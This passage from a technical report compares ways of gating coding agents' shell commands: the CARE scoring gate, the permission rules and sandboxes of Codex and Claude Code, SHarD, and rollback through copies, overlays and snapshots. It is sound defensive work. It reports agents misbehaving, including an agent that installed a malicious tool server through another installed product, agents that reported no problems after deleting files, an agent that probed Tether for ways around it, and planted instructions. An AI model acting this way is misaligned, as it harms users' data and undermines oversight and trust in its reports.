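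However, zones cannot express every useful rule. A project's `.git` folder holds its history and deserves more protection than an ordinary source folder, but both are inside the working area. Jing's model has no zone for a folder that is special because of its name, so ten of the inherited test cases did not get the expected verdict. A designer could add a zone for each such folder, but the zones would gradually become a list of names.

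The gate also checks only files, folders and programs. A command that sends data over the network may have no file as its target, so its location is little help in judging its risk. Jing's original rule sent every command without a target to review. This seemed too cautious for commands that only print text, so Jing relaxed the rule for them.

The original rule had also been catching commands whose target the realiser failed to find, so the change unexpectedly led the gate to allow a recursive deletion that it had previously sent to review. Jing fixed this by keeping the strict rule whenever any operand looks like a path. The checker needs to distinguish commands that have no target from those whose target it failed to find.

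The realiser also marks commands joined by a pipe as undecidable instead of guessing what they do. This is cautious, but it makes the gate less useful for agents that chain most of their commands. Another drawback is that the verdict depends on the state of the disk as well as the command's text, so the same command can have different targets after someone adds a link or deletes a file. The gate still meets the definition of a fixed rule, but only if the files count as part of the context. To reproduce an old decision, a developer would need a record of the command and the state of the files.

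### CARE: adding up the evidence

*CARE* combines several kinds of evidence in one number instead of choosing between matching rules. It gives each command four scores from 0 to 1 and calculates a weighted sum:

```
score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
```

The meaning score depends on what the program does. *CARE* sorts about 250 program names into classes. Programs that only read files get 0, programs that write ordinary files get 0.15, network transfers get 0.40, and destructive programs get 1. Certain options and targets raise the score.

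The path score is the highest risk among the locations the command uses. For the pattern score, *CARE* compares the command with 139 risky patterns and takes the strongest match. It gives full weight to patterns based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and a weight of 0.6 to patterns the researchers added by hand. The structure score rates how the parts of the command connect.

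*CARE* allows commands that score below 0.15, warns about those from 0.15 up to 0.35, and denies the rest. In one example from the paper, a command starts a second shell, which gives it a meaning score of 0.60, and the other three scores are zero:

```
0.3 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18
```

The result is a warning, which in a three-tier system would send the command to the disposable copy. The full version of *CARE* instead sends it to a language model, which correctly classified it as dangerous because it would have set up another program to run later.

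Because of the weights, no single kind of evidence can produce a denial. Even a meaning score of 1 contributes only 0.30, so a destructive program such as `mkfs` would get only a warning for its meaning alone. If the command also names a disk, the path score adds another 0.30, and the total of 0.60 is well above the threshold for denial. In a strictest-match scheme, one rule against `mkfs` would be enough to deny the command.

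*CARE* partly makes up for this with if-then conditions. Before it consults the language model about a warning, it checks whether the command belongs to a high-risk class with a meaning score of at least 0.70, writes to a protected location, touches a secret file or strongly matches a catalogued pattern. Any one of these is enough for a refusal, so the weighted score does not entirely replace rules that work on their own.

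*CARE* gives programs missing from its list a meaning score of 0.35. This equals the threshold for denial, but weighting reduces it to 0.105, so an unknown program runs unless something else about the command raises the score. The paper's strict mode lowers the first threshold to 0.10, so the same program triggers a warning. In a test that lowered only that threshold, the detection rate rose from 75.91% to 96.82%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1.82% to 23.10%. Unknown programs probably account for much of this change, although network transfers, at 0.12, also cross the lower threshold.

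The researchers chose the weights and thresholds by testing them on 1,313 example commands, then left them unchanged for the evaluation. The version without a language model therefore still counts as a set of fixed rules, because the same command in the same context always gets the same score. The full version does not count, because the language model's output determines some of the warnings.

But tuned weights are harder to understand than ordinary rules. *CARE* records each score, so a developer can see how the command that starts a second shell reached 0.18. The only explanation for setting the first threshold at 0.15 rather than 0.20 is that 0.15 worked better on the examples. The choice matters because the paper also offers a mode with a first threshold of 0.20, which would let that command run without a warning.

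Weights are also harder to change safely than a list of rules. Suppose a user wants a warning for ordinary downloads, which score 0.12, and raises the weight for meaning from 0.3 to 0.4. Downloads now score 0.16, which is enough for a warning. But the paper describes a harmless command that copies a finished program to another machine, with a meaning score of 0.40 and a pattern score of 0.75. Its total rises from 0.345 to 0.385, so *CARE* now denies it. With a list of rules, the user could have added one line for the download program without affecting the copying command.

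## What do the command rules of Codex, Claude Code and similar tools look like?

Codex and Claude Code both sort commands with short text rules, and both have a verdict called "allow". In Claude Code, "allow" only skips the request for approval, but in Codex it also runs the command outside the sandbox. A user who copies permissions from Claude Code to Codex can therefore give the agent much more freedom than intended.

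### A Codex rule

Codex loads its rules at startup from files such as `~/.codex/rules/default.rules`. The rule below lets the agent inspect pull requests on GitHub. It comes from *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the settings OpenAI uses for its own staff. This report adds the last two fields to show the full syntax.

```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
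    decision = "allow",
    justification = "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection via gh CLI.",
    match = ["gh pr view 7888", "gh pr list"],
    not_match = ["gh pr merge 7888"],
)
```

The `pattern` field contains the prefix and is the only field a rule must have. The `decision` field contains the verdict.

The `justification` field holds a short explanation that Codex can show when it asks for approval or rejects a command. If a rule forbids a command, OpenAI advises recommending an alternative in this field, such as the search program `rg` instead of `grep`.

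The `match` and `not_match` fields list example commands that the rule should and should not cover. Codex tests these examples when it loads the file, so an author can catch a mistyped pattern before the rule takes effect.

A rule can have one of three decisions:

- `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without asking anyone.
- `prompt` asks the user every time a command matches, and runs it outside the sandbox if the user agrees.
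- `forbidden` blocks the request without asking.

OpenAI's documentation defined `allow` this way in May 2026. In June, another OpenAI page still described rules as a way to allow, prompt for or forbid commands outside the sandbox.

If a rule has no `decision` field, Codex applies `allow`. This default is risky because an author who means to ban a program but forgets the field lets it run without confinement.

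Permission to run a command also removes its confinement. The commands in OpenAI's own rules wouldn't work otherwise, because the default sandbox has no network access. `gh pr view` has to contact GitHub. Another of the company's rules allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect programs running on a cluster of servers. Turning on network access for the whole sandbox would have given it to every command, while a rule makes the exception for only a few.

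However, these commands also lose the sandbox's limits on writing files. An `allow` rule in Codex is therefore suitable only for a command that would be safe to run with the user's full access. `npm test` is a poor candidate because it runs whatever code the project's tests contain. It usually doesn't need a rule, since Codex can run it inside the sandbox without asking.

### Codex's default sandbox

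When Codex starts in a folder under version control, it recommends a preset called Auto. Under this preset, it runs commands in the sandbox without approval and asks the user before a command edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Codex enforces these limits with Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which restricts the files a process can see and change, and seccomp, which restricts the requests a process can make to the kernel.

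The sandbox lets commands write directly to the current project and to temporary folders such as `/tmp`, rather than to copies of them. In the documentation of its newer permission profiles, OpenAI explains that write access includes creating, renaming and deleting files. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (2026), an independent manual, includes a test of these limits. The reader runs one command in the sandbox to create an empty file in the project, which should succeed, and another to create a file in the home directory, which should fail. The guide then tells the reader to delete the project file, since the sandbox does not remove it.

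A few folders inside the project are read-only, including `.git`, which holds the project's history, and `.codex`, which can hold rules and other settings. The agent therefore can't use an ordinary sandboxed command to grant itself new permissions or erase earlier versions of the code. As a side effect, `git commit` fails in the sandbox because it has to write to `.git`.

Protecting the Git history matters because it is the user's main way to recover. OpenAI advises users to start with no uncommitted changes, work on a separate branch and commit often, so they can roll back in small steps. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode instead of Auto. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the user to make the commits. If the agent deletes an hour of uncommitted work, Git may have no copy of it.

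Reading is less restricted than writing. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer however it was configured. According to the *Codex CLI Guide*, the default profile still did not restrict reading in November, but users could define a profile that denied access to particular files, such as the `.env` files where developers often keep passwords. Without such a profile, a command can print a password into the model's prompt even though the command has no network access.

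In these profiles, a more specific path overrides a broader one, so a user can deny access to the `Documents` folder and still allow access to one project inside it. Codex's command rules can't have exceptions like this, because the strictest matching rule always applies.

Users can also choose a stricter approval policy called `untrusted`. Codex then runs without approval only the read-only commands it recognizes as safe, and requires approval for commands that can change something or start other programs. A setting nicknamed `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

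### Claude Code's three lists

Claude Code keeps its rules in a settings file, with a separate list for each verdict. A small project might use these:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Bash(mkfs *)", "Read(./.env)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(git commit *)"]
  }
}
```

The word before the parentheses names a tool, and the text inside specifies which uses of it the rule covers. `Bash` is the shell tool. Under these rules, Claude Code can run `npm test` and `git commit` without approval, needs approval for `git push`, which sends commits to a server, and cannot run `mkfs`.

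A rule can also name a tool without parentheses. If the user denies `Bash` as a whole, Claude Code removes the shell tool from the list of tools it gives the model. With the narrower ban on `mkfs`, the model still has the shell tool and can propose the command, but Claude Code blocks it.

The `Read` rule keeps the built-in file tools from opening `.env`. It also covers shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, such as `cat .env`. But it can't stop a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the operating-system sandbox for protection that covers every process.

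A command such as `npm run build` matches none of these rules, and what happens to it depends on Claude Code's permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In `dontAsk` mode it refuses the command, and in `bypassPermissions` mode it runs it. In auto mode, a second language model reviews the command, so the verdict doesn't come from a fixed rule. Codex has a similar option that sends some approval requests to a reviewing model.

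### The built-in read-only commands

Claude Code's built-in set of read-only commands, which it normally runs without a prompt in every mode, includes:

- `ls`, `pwd`, `cd` and `du`, for moving around folders and examining their contents
- `cat`, `head` and `tail`, for displaying files
- `grep` and `find`, for searching
- `wc`, `diff` and `stat`, for counting, comparing and describing files
- forms of `git` that only read, such as `git status`

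Users can't edit this set, but they can add stricter rules. In a project with confidential documents, for example, an ask rule for `cat *` makes Claude Code request approval before displaying any of them with `cat`.

A command that doesn't change files can still reveal secrets, so Claude Code asks before running some read-only commands. For example, `ps` lists running programs, but one of its options also prints their environment variables, which often contain passwords. Claude Code asks before running `ps` with that option. On Windows, it also asks about any read-only command that names a file on another computer, because just looking up the file can send the user's login credentials to that computer.

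The exceptions also depend on the version. The check on some forms of the `ps` option requires version 2.1.290 or later, so older versions have a weaker checker even with an identical rule file. Codex's built-in lists also change between releases. According to the *Codex CLI Guide*, version 0.144.5 began detecting more forms of forced deletion as dangerous.

### What a saved approval covers

When Claude Code prompts for approval to run `npm test`, the user can approve it once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The second choice saves a rule that also allows `npm test` with any further options, because of the `*`. Anthropic says Claude Code offers this choice only when the prompt can show everything that choice would allow, so some prompts offer only one-time approval.

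Claude Code saves the rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the top of the project. The rule applies to all future sessions in that project, including those that start in a subfolder. If the user approves a compound command this way, Claude Code can save up to five rules for it. But permission to edit files with the built-in tools lasts only until the session ends.

Codex instead saves a permanent approval in the user's home directory, and the rule can apply in projects other than the one where the user granted it. The commands it covers run without the sandbox. OpenAI tells users to check any prefix that Codex suggests carefully before accepting it.

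Projects can also include their own rules, which is risky if a developer downloads a project from a stranger. Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user confirms they trust the folder, but it applies deny and ask rules immediately, since these can only restrict the agent. Codex loads a project's rule files only after the user trusts the project's settings, so any bans in those files don't apply until then either.

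### What Claude Code's sandbox changes

Claude Code can also run shell commands in an operating-system sandbox, which the user has to turn on. By default, turning it on also removes many approval prompts. For example, `npm run build` would need approval in Manual mode but generally runs without a prompt inside the sandbox. Anthropic reasons that the sandbox's limits replace the general request for approval.

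Once the sandbox is on, commands inside it run without a prompt even if the user has put `Bash` in the ask list to approve every shell command. That rule still applies to commands that run outside the sandbox, such as those the user has excluded from it. Users who want to keep the prompts inside the sandbox can change the `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed` setting. A narrower rule such as `Bash(git push *)` still works there, so naming the commands they particularly want to check is more reliable than using a rule for the whole shell.

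With its sandbox on, Claude Code is much like Codex under the Auto preset, since most commands run without approval but within limits. The main difference is that an allow rule in Claude Code, such as one for `npm test`, doesn't exempt the command from the sandbox, because the user chooses those exemptions separately.

The sandbox covers only shell tools and the processes they start, while permission rules also cover file and web tools. Anthropic recommends using both, because the sandbox still limits a command even if a planted instruction has caused the model to propose it.

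### SHarD: a short list of bans

A rule set can also do without approvals. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, presents SHarD, a demonstration harness that a team can install with one command. It adds security controls to Pi, an open-source harness. One of them is a list of regular expressions for forbidden shell commands, each with a priority and a message. A rule against deleting folders might contain the following (the wording is hypothetical):

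```
pattern:   \brmdir\b
priority:  1
message:   Folder deletion is disabled. Ask the user to do it.
```

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word. When the model calls the shell tool, a hook compares the whole command with each pattern before anything runs. If one matches, the hook blocks the command, shows the message to the user and tells the agent. SHarD comes with only two rules, against `rm` and `rmdir`, the standard programs for deleting files and folders. Every other command runs inside a separate sandbox called nono.

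Users can build something similar in Claude Code. Anthropic suggests allowing the whole `Bash` tool and adding a hook that rejects specific commands. Every other command then runs without a prompt.

Without a copy tier, SHarD has to refuse every deletion that matches, including useful ones such as removing an outdated test or clearing earlier build results.

Gore compared this control with the equivalent bans in Claude Code and Codex. In the tests of tool restrictions, SHarD scored 100%, compared with 50% for unmodified Pi. Claude Code's score rose from 50% to 100% after Gore added the ban on deletion, but Codex's stayed at 50%. Gore attributes this to differences between the products' permission mechanisms.

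But judging by the published scores, this category contained only two of the study's 23 tests, so the whole improvement is one point. Gore designed the tests to check whether each control worked at all, not how reliably. They are enough to show that a hook can block a deletion command, but they provide very little evidence about which product has the better rules.

An incident from the same study better shows what such a list leaves out. Gore asked the unmodified Pi agent to install a malicious tool server, which Pi doesn't support. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there instead. A ban on `rm` and `rmdir` would not have stopped this, but a sandbox could have, by keeping the agent out of Claude Code's folder.

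### How the tools compare

The table shows what happens to shell commands in four configurations. For Claude Code, it assumes Manual mode.

| Configuration | Runs unconfined without approval | Runs in a sandbox without approval | Needs approval | Refused | Can the system discard the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Auto preset | Commands with an `allow` rule | Most other commands | Network access, writing outside the workspace, commands with a `prompt` rule | Commands with a `forbidden` rule | No, but the user can return to an earlier Git commit |
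| Claude Code, sandbox off | Built-in read-only commands and those with an allow rule | None | Most other commands and those with an ask rule | Commands with a deny rule | No permission rule provides for it |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Allowed commands that the user has excluded from the sandbox | Most commands | Commands with a specific ask rule, and some that can't run in the sandbox | Commands with a deny rule | No permission rule provides for it |
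| SHarD | None | Everything except the banned commands | None | `rm` and `rmdir` | No |

None of these configurations has a true copy tier, so an author can't write a rule that means "run this command and let me discard the result". Where the three-tier scheme would use a disposable copy, these tools ask a person, confine the command or refuse it. OpenCode, Zed and JetBrains's Junie also use a request for approval as their middle verdict. These are the best-documented rule systems, but they cover only a small part of the market, and a product can have an undo function that is separate from its command rules.

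Codex's cloud version comes closest to having a disposable-copy tier. It runs the agent in a container that OpenAI manages, so the agent's commands can't reach files on the user's computer. But the whole task runs in the container, and there is no rule for which commands go there. The systems that protect individual commands with a copy or snapshot, such as Yan's prototype and Caper, come from research papers.

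## How does a command run in a disposable copy, and what can the copy not undo?

A system can save a snapshot before a command changes the real files, or it can run the command on a copy and transfer the changes after a check. In both cases, keeping the changes is called a commit, and returning to the earlier state is called a rollback.

Suppose an agent runs a formatter that rewrites 40 source files, and the computer loses power halfway through. If the system took a snapshot and ran the formatter in the real project, the project now contains a mixture of old and new files, and someone has to restore the snapshot after restarting. Running the formatter in a disposable copy would have left the real project unchanged. A copy also keeps half-finished changes away from the user's editor and other programs. But transferring the finished changes to the real project takes time, and it can go wrong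 if the real files have changed in the meantime. A snapshot needs no transfer, so the system commits the changes by deleting the snapshot.

### Ways to save or copy the files

The simplest method is to duplicate every file, which works on any computer. The time and disk space this takes depend on the size of the project, even if the command changes only one line. A copy in another folder protects the originals only from commands that stay in that folder. A command that writes to a file by its full path, such as `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, changes the original. To prevent this, a sandbox has to block writing outside the copy, or the system has to make the copy appear at the original path.

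Some filesystems, such as ZFS, can take a snapshot without copying the data. When a program overwrites part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data elsewhere and keeps the old data for the snapshot. Taking a snapshot is therefore almost instant and uses very little space at first. But a snapshot usually covers a whole storage area, so rolling back can erase unrelated work that other programs have saved there since.

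An overlay filesystem stores only the differences. Linux's version, OverlayFS, places an empty upper layer over the real files. When a command changes a file, the system copies that file into the upper layer and changes it there. When a command deletes a file, the system adds a marker that hides the real one. For a project with three files, the result could look like this:

```
Real files:       app.py             notes.txt   old.log
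Upper layer:      app.py (changed)               old.log (deleted)   report.txt (new)
Command's view:   app.py (changed)   notes.txt                       report.txt
```

To roll back, the system deletes the upper layer. To commit, it applies the contents of that layer to the real files.

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents `try`, which users can type in front of almost any command to run it in an overlay. For example, `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete` deletes every file with "tmp" in its name, and `find` has no option to preview the deletions. `try -n` runs the same command in an overlay, lists the files deleted there, and then discards the changes. Without `-n`, the user can apply all, some or none of the changes.

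A later command can also start from changes that `try` has stored but not yet applied. Agents need this because their commands build on each other. For example, an agent may install a package in one command and use it in the next.

Containers often use overlays too. Caper, a container-based system from Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot before each command. The snapshot takes a median of 347 milliseconds, and the new layer is typically a few hundred bytes. A rollback takes 972 milliseconds. In total, the container work adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

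Some systems start a new sandbox or container for every command, so the start-up time matters. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give these approximate figures:

| Tool | Type of isolation | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | Restricted Linux process | 6 ms |
| firejail, bubblewrap | Restricted Linux process | 30 ms |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 100 ms |
| gVisor | Container with a substitute kernel | 200 ms |
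| Docker without administrator rights | Container | 300 ms |

For 200 commands, this adds up to about a minute with Docker and just over a second with Sandlock. A system can avoid most of the difference by keeping one container open for the whole task, as Caper does until it has to roll back.

The figures are rough. Wang and Zheng, who developed Sandlock, describe measurements only for Sandlock and an ordinary Docker installation. A tool can also start quickly without making a copy. In their comparison, firejail and bubblewrap give a process access to real folders, so its changes reach the real files. Sandlock can redirect changes to a separate folder and then commit, discard or keep them for inspection, but the 6-millisecond figure comes from a test of its basic restrictions. Redirecting changes adds work whenever a command uses a file, and the paper doesn't measure how much.

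### Yan's prototype

Yan's prototype takes a snapshot by copying the whole workspace, then runs the command on the real files. In slightly simplified form, its algorithm is:

```
 1  classify the command
 2  if it is unsafe:
 3      return the error "Policy Violation"
 4  if it is safe:
 5      run it and return its output
 6  copy the workspace
 7  run the command on the real files
 8  if the exit code is not 0:
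 9      restore the workspace from the copy
10      return the error "State Rolled Back"
11  otherwise:
12      delete the copy
13      return the output
```

Lines 1 to 5 assign each command a tier and handle those in the forbidden and run tiers, so only commands in the copy tier reach line 6.

After running the command (line 7), the system checks the command's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success. If the code is anything else, the system restores the files and tells the agent about the rollback (lines 9 and 10). If it is 0, the system commits the changes by deleting the copy, then returns the command's output (lines 12 and 13).

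Yan tested the prototype on a Python project of about 250 MB, in ten scenarios that included valid commands, syntax errors, destructive commands and package conflicts. Yan reports that, in 20 attempts of each kind, the prototype ran every read-only command, blocked every destructive one, restored the files after every failure and kept every valid change.

These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how it would handle unfamiliar commands. The eighty attempts were based on ten scenarios, so they probably include many repeats, and a fixed rule gives a repeated command the same verdict each time.

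More seriously, line 8 checks only whether the command succeeded. If an agent deletes a folder of source code, the command normally succeeds and returns 0, so the prototype keeps the deletion and destroys the copy that could have reversed it.

Agents often fail to notice such damage. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports of actual harm or working attacks that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately stated that no problems had occurred.

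The exit code can also cause unnecessary rollbacks. `grep` returns 1 when it finds no matching text, and test programs usually return a nonzero code when a test fails. If the rules sent a test command to the copy tier and a test failed, the algorithm as written would undo the command's file changes and return an error instead of its output, so the agent couldn't find out which test had failed. Returning the output along with the error would fix this, but the system would still need a better way than the exit code to decide whether to keep the changes.

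Yan also measured how long an average `pip install` took. It needed 4.69 seconds on its own and 6.51 seconds with the prototype. The paper describes the difference as an overhead of 14.5%, but its own timings give a much higher figure:

```
(6.51 − 4.69) / 4.69 = 0.388, or about 39%
```

A percentage is a poor measure of the extra time, because most of that time goes to copying the workspace. At the same speed, copying a 5 GB project would take about 36 seconds before every command in this tier, even one that finishes instantly. Yan's test machine used ZFS, so the prototype could have taken a snapshot without copying the files, but Yan chose ordinary copying so that it would also work on other filesystems.

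### Judging what the command did

A system has better grounds for a decision if it checks what the command actually did. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed rules. It runs each command in an overlay and records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that can hold each request before it leaves the machine.

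Tether translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading, and checks them against a written policy. It commits the file changes only if the policy allows every action.

The policy also uses labels that follow data from file to file. In the paper's example, a company's server inventory is labeled "sensitive". The agent uploads a harmless status report, copies the inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second because the report file now has the inventory's label.

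Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope. It wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless sessions (2.3%) in one benchmark and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) in the other. On the same sessions, Claude Code's model-based auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions with its default settings.

But the perfect score excludes sessions with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that only someone who understands the content could recognise. For example, an agent could add a security flaw to a source file it has permission to edit, and Tether would record this as an ordinary change. By the paper's count, 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require this kind of understanding.

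The researchers also refined the policy by running it on sessions from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks. The final policy has 24 rules, and each task needs its own labels and permitted addresses. Some false alarms would be hard to remove. If a command searches every file on the computer and opens a secret one, Tether treats the agent as having read the secret and may block its later actions. This caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

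Long before coding agents, researchers built systems that run an operation provisionally, check its effects and commit them only if they are safe. Sistla and colleagues cite two examples, 2003 work by Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar on running untrusted programs in isolation and a 2006 system by Shankar and Karlof for protecting privacy in web browsers. `try` applies the idea to the command line, and Tether builds on it.

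Caper relies on a language model instead of a written policy. It gives the model a report that lists lasting file changes, attempted network connections, printed output and any attempts to read files that hold passwords. For small text files, the report also shows which lines changed. The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record of system calls.

In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`. This command follows instructions in a project file called a Makefile, which in this case also deleted three tables. The report showed the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The model blocked the command, and Caper restored the files. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the update script. If the decision had been based on the exit code, the deletions would have been kept as long as the command finished normally.

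In the SABER benchmark, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without any approval step, compared with 6.7% with Caper. Wu and colleagues also created 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool damages a file. Of these, 71.6% ended in harm without an approval step and 7.8% with Caper.

Each of the 102 tasks also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in only 1.0% of the safe versions. Without the report, the same model blocked the command in 61.8% of them and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. Giving the model a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the model again blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. Observing the effects was therefore most useful for recognising harmless commands.

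The second test suits Caper particularly well because all the hidden harm consists of deleting or overwriting files, which is easy to detect by comparing the files. Caper also hinders the user's work. Agents completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks safely with it, compared with 57.4% without approval. The model takes a median of 3.2 seconds to decide on each command, much longer than the snapshot takes.

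Zhong and colleagues let the agent and the user decide which changes to keep. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps all changes separate until the user commits them. It also shows the agent what each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them.

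Wu and colleagues tested this method on their 102 dangerous tasks. Agents undid changes in 66 of them, and only 3 of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks where the agent undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. These results probably underestimate YoloFS as a whole, since the researchers judged the files before any final review by a user. But they show that an agent can overlook damage even when given a list of changes.

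### Network requests

A copy can only restore the files it covers. In the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42% of the harm reached beyond the project, for example to system files or personal documents. Unlike a copy of the project folder, an overlay across the whole filesystem could protect these files.

No copy can reverse a network request, so the simplest solution is to block the network, as Caper does and `try` can do with an option. But `pip install` needs the network to download packages, so a system can instead allow connections only to package servers. Wu and colleagues argue that this doesn't interfere with rollback, because the downloaded files are saved in the container and disappear when Caper restores it.

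A network request can send data out as well as bring it in. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker may be able to receive data through the same network address as a legitimate service. Sandlock can therefore restrict requests by web address and type, so a rule could allow downloads from one part of a site and block uploads. It can apply such rules to encrypted connections only if the program trusts a special certificate from the sandbox. Similarly, Tether's prototype can decrypt web requests only for services that the researchers simulate.

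Holding requests in a proxy lets the system block them, but it often has to decide before the command finishes because most programs wait for a reply before they continue. Tether therefore checks each request against what the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. If the command later breaks the policy, Tether can discard the file changes but cannot recall requests it has already forwarded.

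Wang and Zheng suggest holding web requests until the system commits the command's changes. This could work for a program that sends a notification and doesn't need a response. It wouldn't work for `pip`, which has to download a package before installing it. Wu and colleagues suggest a proxy that returns placeholder responses. The system could then record what a command tried to send, but a program might behave differently after receiving a false response.

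### Changes in remote services

A command can also start a cloud server, delete a remote database or send an email. Restoring a local snapshot doesn't undo any of these, so the system would need a compensating action, which offsets the first one. In Yan's example, an agent starts a server on Amazon's cloud and then fails a later check, so the system would have to shut down the server as well as restore the local files.

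This approach comes from database research. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones with compensating actions, and that these actions do not necessarily reverse every outside effect. *Atomix* (2026) illustrates the limits with a travel booking. The customer can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel for a fee, but nobody can unsend the confirmation email.

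Atomix therefore holds back irreversible actions until it determines that they can safely take effect. *Cordon* (2026) also delays outside effects until it has checked the whole transaction, and guarantees full rollback only for recoverable local data. A coding agent working this way would prepare an email or a software release but not send or publish it until the other work had passed its checks.

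Compensation is also difficult when it's unclear whether an action succeeded. If a request to create a server times out, the server may or may not exist. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the outcome remains unknown unless the service provides a way to resolve it, such as a status check or a safe way to repeat the request.

Even a successful compensating action can leave some effects in place. If a server ran for an hour before the system shut it down, that hour is still billed. A customer may already have acted on a mistaken email before a correction arrives. If a command deletes a remote database that has no backup, there may be no compensating action.

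A general-purpose checker can't realistically be built to reverse every remote operation that a shell command could start. Commands that publish software, change production services or send messages are therefore poor candidates for the copy tier unless the service has its own undo function. It is safer to forbid these commands or require a person's approval.

Remote services could make this easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that they accept an identifier for each task and reverse everything connected with that task. They could also treat changes as tentative until the agent confirms them. But these proposals depend on the companies that run the services, and most services are designed for occasional, deliberate requests from people.

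### Secrets and running processes

An overlay normally lets a command read the real files, including the user's passwords and keys. If the command prints a password, the harness may send it to the company that runs the model. The command might not have changed any files, so a rollback would have nothing to restore, and as Zhong and colleagues put it, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The user has to replace the password, and even that doesn't undo anything an attacker has already done with it.

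Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks in their study. On SABER, where about a quarter of the tasks involve information leaks or outbound traffic, 21.2% of tasks had a harmful outcome with YoloFS. This is slightly worse than the 19.7% without approval, but the two tests used different harnesses. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to credentials that the agent had already sent.

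A system has to prevent this kind of harm in advance. `try` can hide chosen files from a command, and Tether can refuse to let the agent read files labeled "secret". Caper keeps a command's output from the agent until the model has approved it. Caper reports when the output appears to contain a password, but leaves out the password.

Some commands leave a process running after they finish. For example, an agent may start a local web server and use it to test a site over its next ten commands. If the system restores only the files, the server keeps running. It may keep using data from before the rollback, and if it can write to the real files, it could change them again.

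Tether pauses any background processes and resumes or ends them once it has a verdict. But its detailed tracing stops when the main command exits, so it can't check what a resumed process does later. A strict policy can block background processes altogether, which also prevents the agent from running a test server.

Caper's snapshot contains only files, and when Caper removes a container, it ends the processes inside. If the agent started a test server three commands earlier, a rollback would stop the server, and the agent would have to start it again.

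### Commands that behave differently in the copy

A command may behave differently in a copy because the network is missing, a file is hidden or a service returns a false answer. Its effects can also depend on time or chance. For example, a cleanup script that deletes files older than 30 days could delete more files tomorrow than it did today.

A system should therefore transfer the changes from the copy instead of running the command again on the real files. Caper runs each command only once and keeps the resulting container if the model approves. `try` and Tether apply the recorded changes from the overlay. This way, only changes that the user, policy or model has checked reach the real files.

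This doesn't help if the harm comes later. A malicious program could detect that it is being observed and do nothing harmful, or add an instruction to a file that a later command will execute. Caper asks its model to look for such delayed effects, but Wu and colleagues did not test it against an attacker trying to deceive it. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether with an agent that tried to bypass it. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the weaknesses the agent found. That test covered only ten tasks and excluded actions outside Tether's scope.

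Lamprou and colleagues intend `try` to protect against mistakes and accidents. They explicitly exclude malicious programs that know about `try` and attempt to get around it.

### Conflicts with other changes

Suppose an agent's formatter takes two minutes to run in a copy, and the user corrects a line in `app.py` during that time. The copy still contains the old line, so if the system transfers the copy's version of `app.py` back, the user's correction disappears. Rolling back to a snapshot can also erase work that the user saved after the snapshot.

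The system can detect conflicts by recording each file's state when the command starts and comparing it with the real file before committing. If the file has changed in both the copy and the real directory, the system can stop and show the user the difference, or try to merge the two versions. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes a similar method for several agents working at once, in which each agent has a private copy and a merge step reveals conflicts.

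Checking files one at a time can still miss conflicts between them. If the agent renames a function in one file while the user adds a call to the old name in another, the two changes don't overlap, but the program no longer works. Running the project's tests after the merge may reveal this. Applying only some of a command's changes can also break things. For example, an installed package may not work if the user accepts its program files but rejects its settings.

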